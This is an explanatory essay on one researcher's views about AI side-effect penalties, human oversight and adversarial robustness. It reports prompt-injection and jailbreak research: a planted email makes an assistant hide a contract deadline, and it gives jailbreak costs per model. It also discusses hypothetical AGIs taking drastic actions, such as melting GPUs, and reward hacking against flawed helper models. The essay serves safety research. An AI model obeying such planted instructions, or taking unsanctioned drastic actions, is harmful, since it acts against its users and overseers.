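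This agrees with the algorithm that Krakovna and colleagues published, which gives no bonus for a goal that the double never reaches. Their proof that the method avoids interference leads to the same result, because it shows that no course of action can get a larger bonus than doing nothing in a world without chance. The bonus is never negative, so if doing nothing gets zero, everything else does too.

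The failure depends on several assumptions, one of which is that the hostile AGI destroys almost everything. If it left the double able to complete five of the ten tasks, two of which needed the vase, the bonus would be 0.5λ for taking the detour and 0.3λ for breaking the vase. The robot would still take the detour if λ were above 1.5. A higher λ can therefore make up for partial destruction in the baseline, but not for total destruction.

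The penalty also depends on when the vase is broken. The algorithm assumes that the double stops idling once a future task begins, so the double can complete tasks until the hostile AGI makes them impossible. If that happens on day 100, breaking the vase on day 5 still reduces the bonus for 95 days, but breaking it on day 101 has no penalty.

For this failure to occur, the agent must also foresee the disaster. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues approximated the double from what the agent had seen happen when it did nothing. Where the agent had not tried doing nothing, they assumed that the world would stay the same. An agent built that way would keep its bonus, because it would not simulate a hostile AGI it had never encountered. The failure is more likely in an agent that forecasts well, although accumulated errors in a long simulation could also produce a ruined baseline by accident.

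Schimpf and Fluri's bonus of zero also depends on counting only "reasonable" future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues draw tasks from every possible state, including those of a ruined world. Suppose there are ten intact states and ten ruined ones, and the double, living in the ruined world, can reach only the ruined ones. The first AGI gets a bonus of 0.5λ if it could still ruin the world itself, and nothing if it has made ruin impossible. The vase is unprotected either way, so the argument still holds, but the remaining bonus rewards the AGI for keeping a catastrophe possible.

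None of this requires an AGI. If a household robot puts out a kitchen fire that would have burned the house down, the house still burns in the comparison world where the robot did nothing. From then on, the robot can break anything the fire would have destroyed without losing any bonus. Krakovna made a related point on AXRP, saying that a world in which the agent never acted becomes less relevant as a comparison over time.

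Relative reachability has the same flaw if it uses the same baseline. It penalizes only options that the baseline has and the agent lacks, and a ruined baseline has none. AUP would do worse with that baseline. In the vase example, all five auxiliary goals are worth 0 in the ruined world. The detour keeps all five at 1, for a penalty of λ, while breaking the vase keeps only three at 1, for a penalty of 0.6λ. The robot would be better off breaking the vase even if both routes were equally quick. Krakovna and colleagues had seen the same incentive in their tests of relative reachability, when an agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back.

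AUP and the later version of relative reachability avoid this problem by using a stepwise baseline. The comparison starts from the real world, where the danger has passed and the vase is intact, so breaking the vase still has a penalty of 0.4λ. But this baseline gives an agent no reason to close the front door before the wind knocks the vase over. Krakovna has suggested a compromise that resets the baseline whenever the agent completes part of its task, though she called it ad hoc. A reset after the rescue would protect the vase again, but the penalty would no longer count any damage the agent had done before the reset.

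The do-nothing baseline is meant to stop the agent from taking the customer's sushi. Without it, the future-tasks bonus would give the agent a reason to take the sushi and the AGI a reason to stop its hostile rival, since each action would preserve future tasks. The baseline removes both incentives because the sushi and the earth would both be gone if the agent did nothing. To treat the two cases differently, the method would have to include the fact that people want the customer to eat and do not want the earth destroyed.

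### Letting people decide

People could supply that judgment, and readers who commented on *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* proposed ways to do it. One suggested treating the restriction as a prior, a starting assumption that dominates at first but can fade as the agent learns. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had similarly proposed using their bonus as the starting point for a reward function that the agent learns from people.

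Schimpf agreed that it seems sensible to start with tighter restrictions. The idea reminded him of finding a region of attraction in control theory, the set of starting conditions from which a system settles back into a stable state. A glider may recover from a 10-degree roll but not from an 80-degree one, and engineers can explore the safe range without leaving it. The comparison works well for things that come in degrees, such as how much furniture a robot may move, but less well for the GPUs, because melting a few would reveal little about the effects of melting them all, and nobody could undo the damage.

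An agent also needs a trustworthy source to learn from if it is to drop a restriction safely. If it relaxes its limits because this earns more reward, it will be learning from an unsafe reward function. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a setting in which the agent learns its true objective only later. Until then, it does best by balancing its imperfect reward against its ability to carry out a range of future tasks. The agent can stop being cautious in this way once it learns its objective, but someone still has to supply the right one, and a hostile AGI might act before that happens.

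Another commenter, whom Schimpf addresses as Ben, proposed an agent that stops when its task seems to require a high-impact action and reports the conflict to a human supervisor. The supervisor could then rewrite the task to allow the side effect. Schimpf liked the idea but replied that almost every decision involves a conflict, because doing one thing means giving up another. Taken literally, the rule would require a person to review nearly every decision, so he thought it promising only for systems that make few decisions. A side-effect measure could reduce the number of reviews if the agent asked only when its deviation from the baseline passed some limit, such as 0.3 in the vase example.

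Schimpf's other doubt, which is harder to answer, was whether a person could understand an AGI's plan or the consequences of doing nothing. A supervisor who has to decide whether an AGI should melt the world's GPUs needs to know whether a hostile AGI is really coming, but may have to rely on what the first AGI says. Schimpf connected this problem to interpretability, to research on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, and to the limits of prediction. Ben agreed that human understanding was important and harder to achieve than he had first thought.

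Ben then suggested that the system learn to predict how people would resolve such conflicts, and act alone when its confidence passed a threshold. Schimpf expected the threshold to be hard to set, because the probability an agent assigns to an action depends on how many options it has. An agent with two equally good plans might assign each a probability of 0.5, while one with ten equally good plans would assign each 0.1. With a threshold of 0.4, the first agent could act and the second could not, although the second agent's plans may be just as safe.

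This objection applies to the probability that the agent will choose a plan. It is much weaker if the agent estimates whether a person would approve each plan, since it could be 95% sure of approval for all ten. But these estimates would be least reliable for drastic actions, because people have approved so few that the agent would have almost no examples to learn from.

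## How does Schimpf think claims about future AI can be judged?

In 2022 there was no AGI on which to test methods for dealing with side effects, so Schimpf and Fluri argued from premises. In each part of their essay they state axioms, give reasons for believing them, and draw numbered conclusions. They ran no experiments but said they would look to add some if the ideas had merit. They also expected "to be partially wrong", since their views had changed while they were writing. Schimpf has not published a general account of how to judge claims about future AI, but this essay, a later post on robustness and some forum comments show how he judges them.

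### Axioms and conclusions

Numbered axioms make it easy to see where a reader disagrees. Someone who thinks a simulator could fully prepare an AGI for the world can reject the axiom that it couldn't, and the argument for guarantees before first use then fails. In the appendix, Schimpf and Fluri give the line numbers of the future-tasks algorithm that their steps depend on, so anyone can check whether the bonus falls to zero.

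The layout also makes missing premises easier to see. The argument for guarantees is that an unready AGI could cause a catastrophe, so full protection is needed from the first step. This argument also needs the premise that the risk is too large to accept, which is not among the axioms. A new driver could kill someone on the first day, but people still let new drivers onto the road because the risk is small enough.

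This method also cannot show that the axioms are true. A mathematician can stipulate an axiom, but Schimpf and Fluri's axioms are mostly claims about the world, and doubts about them add up. If a conclusion follows from three axioms that are each 90% likely, the argument guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 70% likely. With six such axioms, that minimum falls to 40%.

Adam Shimi, who helped organize the 2022 camp and commented on a draft of the essay, has argued that alignment research needs ways of gaining knowledge beyond experiment. Shimi compares the field to seeking a cure for a disease that has not appeared yet. Scientists normally test predictions against the world, and engineers build something, watch it fail and fix it. Researchers can't do either directly with a system that doesn't exist, and they may get only one attempt with a dangerous one. Shimi thinks experiments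 on present systems still help, but that researchers have to think much harder than usual about what the results imply for later systems.

Shimi looks for other methods in theoretical computer science. One is reduction, which compares the difficulty of two problems. If someone can't run 5 km, they can't run a marathon either, so the best way to show that a problem is hard is to show that even an easy version is hard. Schimpf and Fluri's argument about prediction works this way, although they don't call it a reduction. It concerns an AGI with a complete set of human values, and one with incomplete values would be no better at foreseeing the results of its actions.

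Another of Shimi's examples is the barrier, a result showing that a whole class of arguments cannot settle a question. Shimi reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that a system's competence does not determine its goals, as a barrier. It means we can't infer that a system clever enough to understand what people want will want the same things, though it doesn't show that AI will have bad goals.

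### Eight reasons to care about robustness

Claims about robustness are easier to test because the failures already happen in existing systems. In January 2024 Schimpf published *The Case for Robustness*, a list of eight reasons for concern, also posted on the forum LessWrong as "Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment". In it he responds to people who set the problem aside because it looks unsolvable, or because they expect good benchmark results and more capable models to resolve it.

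Three of the reasons explain why weaknesses might persist. Models trained on similar data share them, the known fixes don't address their causes, and testers can't tell when they have found every weakness.

Four more concern the consequences. An attacker might use a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, to run code on someone else's computer. Systems of many AIs might become too complex to manage. A model with good values might still misbehave. If models grow more capable but stay vulnerable, people with less and less skill might be able to do enormous harm.

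The remaining reason is the most speculative. Schimpf mentions evidence that humans react to some of the attacks that fool groups of vision models, and worries that someone could use this to create unnaturally powerful stimuli.

### Shared weaknesses

Schimpf expects attacks on one model to keep working on others because few text datasets are on the scale of the internet. Models that learn from similar text may rely on the same misleading cues.

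Some evidence comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants attacked AI agents by hiding instructions in material an agent reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked on several families of models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

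This fits Schimpf's prediction but doesn't confirm his explanation. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, which models could share even if their training data differed. Participants could also adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer. The researchers also released 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen, a model from Alibaba, but worked on none of the closed models, so the overlap is far from complete.

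Even at the lowest rate, a persistent attacker could succeed. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance, 200 attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attackers would usually do worse than the competition's participants, who could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with success rates near 100%. The lower rates in 2026 don't measure progress, because that competition used new scenarios and usually also required the agent's reply to hide the attack.

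So far, there is little evidence that more capable models are harder to fool. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between capability and robustness. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that capability scores explained only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted jailbreaks.

### Treating symptoms

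Schimpf argues that researchers have no scalable way to remove the cause of these failures. Their main remedy is adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks during training so that it learns to resist them. He makes an exception for ℓp attacks, which change an input, such as an image, by a small amount, as measured by some mathematical distance. Certification methods can prove that no such change below a given size will fool the model.

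That exception is generous. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that a leading certification method could guarantee the right label for 77.8% of a standard set of photographs against very small changes. When the permitted change was three times as large, though still invisible to people, the share fell to 54.6%. The best ordinary classifier labeled 91% of unaltered photographs correctly.

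Treating symptoms has made some language models much harder to jailbreak. Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, and he credits engineering effort for such gains. But testers still broke every system. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes universal jailbreaks, each effective across a range of harmful requests, in every system the institute tested.

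In July 2026, FAR.AI put dollar figures on these differences in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Its researchers built tools that automatically combine known jailbreak techniques, then estimated what an attacker using them would spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to get harmful information in every field they tested, and jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. They found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

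FAR.AI adds that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that has a defense. The failures that were easiest to cause in 2026 therefore came from developers who hadn't used remedies their competitors already had, or hadn't used them well enough. Schimpf's list doesn't distinguish between failing to use a remedy properly and not having one. His deeper claim still holds, though, because a model can resist every known kind of attack while the underlying cause remains.

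### When nobody finds an attack

Schimpf also warns that failing to find an attack doesn't mean there isn't one. If testers try 300,000 random prompts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100,000 such prompts would work. But attackers don't choose prompts at random, and they may need only one that works.

Good average performance can be misleading, as the Go program KataGo shows. It plays at a superhuman level, but researchers at FAR.AI trained an opponent to exploit it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Go was a demanding test because a Go program's purpose is to resist opponents.

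One detail of Schimpf's argument is now out of date. He wrote that people had jailbroken language models with patterns that no optimizer had yet found. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automated testing has improved, but the result also suggests that earlier tests of strong defenses missed something.

A failed search is some evidence, and a longer, more varied search that fails is better evidence. FAR.AI's $14,000 estimate is useful because it shows roughly how much searching had been done without success. FAR.AI calls the result "not a certificate of safety", partly because it tested a representative set of attacks rather than every possible one. It also found that, for some models, an expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

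### Good values in a vulnerable system

The most far-reaching reason on Schimpf's list is that an AI system's good values may not matter if outsiders can make it misbehave and people rely on it heavily enough. In one scenario from the 2026 competition, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted message gets the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. This can happen even if the assistant has no bad goals. Asking the user to approve the summary would not help much, because it looks ordinary and gives them no reason to object.

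Heavy use makes the problem worse. If an assistant received 10,000 hostile messages a day and 0.5% of them worked, it would act against its users 50 times a day. The damage could also spread between linked agents, and Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work on attacks that copy themselves from one agent to another.

FAR.AI was less worried about this in 2023. It argued that an aligned system with exploitable weaknesses would not necessarily be dangerous, especially if it could improve itself and repair them. The disagreement is over whether the first failures are recoverable. People can correct an assistant that hides one email, but if someone tricks an AGI into releasing a pathogen, nobody may be able to repair it afterwards.

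FAR.AI was more concerned about helper models, which train or check the main system. Suppose a helper scores a robot's plans and the robot learns to maximize the score. If the helper gives high scores to certain plans that break the vase, training will push the robot toward those plans. This can happen without an outside attacker, and the robot may never acquire good values. Schimpf's list does not mention this route, but the route strengthens his case that robustness matters for alignment. FAR.AI's subjective guess was a 20% chance of solving robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of solving it only afterwards, and a 35% chance of never solving it.

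For misuse, the weakest available model matters most. Schimpf quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's quip that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. An attacker who can get what they need from a $58 jailbreak is unaffected if another developer raises the price of jailbreaking its model from $14,000 to $28,000. But Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, so some of the most dangerous knowledge had better protection. A jailbreak also provides only information, and an attacker would still need materials and practical skill.

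### Surprises in machine learning

Schimpf, whose later stipend covered work on the limits of predictability, discussed Gato in a 2022 exchange. This DeepMind model used a single network for hundreds of tasks, including video games, image captions and robot control. Schimpf was struck that catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, seemed to be less of a problem than before. DeepMind had trained Gato with far less computing power than the largest language models required, so he thought more training might still bring surprises.

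His examples of past surprises were double descent and grokking. In double descent, performance improves as a model grows, then gets worse, then improves again. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones, but starts to get those right after much more training. Schimpf had expected neither, so his "prior is that unexpected stuff happens".

A member of DeepMind's safety team replied that surprises can slow progress as well as speed it up, so someone who expects AGI between 2035 and 2055 might widen the range to 2030–2060 but has no reason to move the middle. The researcher also thought that double descent and grokking had made almost no difference to the most capable systems. Schimpf asked whether large language models weren't already showing double descent. The researcher had the impression that developers didn't train them to the point of fitting all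 their training data, where the effect would appear.

The reply seems right about Schimpf's examples, which were surprises about how networks learn and give little evidence about when AGI will arrive. But such surprises can change how much an objection to current methods matters. For example, Schimpf and Fluri criticized the side-effect methods of 2022 for needing a warm-up, and language-model agents later turned out to start with much general knowledge of their surroundings.

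### Would governments recognize a warning?

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, So8res (2022) doubted that a smaller AI disaster would persuade governments to act before a larger one, as some people hope. The post pointed out that even after COVID-19, governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities, such as spreading more easily. So8res expected AI to be much harder to regulate, because few people profit from gain-of-function research, whereas powerful economic interests favor rapid AI development.

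Schimpf agreed that a warning would not do much good now, but he explained the lack of a ban differently. As he understood it, the official account was that the virus had passed to people from animals. A government that believes this has not seen a warning about laboratories, so its inaction is little evidence of how it would respond to one. He was still somewhat hopeful that governments mainly fail to see problems, and can act on the ones they do see. He also suggested studying warnings in other fields to learn how people interpret them.

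Other commenters gave historical examples relevant to this hope. Governments banned chemical weapons and ozone-damaging CFCs once they recognized the danger, but chemical weapons had limited military value and industry could replace CFCs fairly easily. One commenter recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. AI is useful and profitable, so recognizing a danger may not be enough. The slow spread of nuclear weapons is more encouraging because many states had reason to want them. However, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit that spread and could pressure smaller countries.

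Several commenters also pointed out that a warning might draw more researchers into alignment or make AI companies more willing to adopt particular safety techniques, even if no new law followed.

### Resources for newcomers

Schimpf's comments on introductory material show that he prefers to see arguments laid out before they are judged. He praised *Slowing AI*, Zach Stein-Perlman's (2023) reading list on ways to slow AI development, for being short and "not dripping with personal takes". He wanted more lists like it to help people enter the field. He also suggested adding Dan Hendrycks's agenda for machine-learning research that improves alignment without making AI more capable, an idea he favored. Commenting on another summary of the field, he asked why its list of training programs left out AI Safety Camp, where he had begun his alignment work.

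His robustness post follows the same pattern. It gives each reason in a sentence or two, and he hoped to develop it into a survey showing which arguments worry people. In January 2024 Schimpf wrote on his website that more posts were coming, but his forum profile lists only the 2022 essay and the robustness post.
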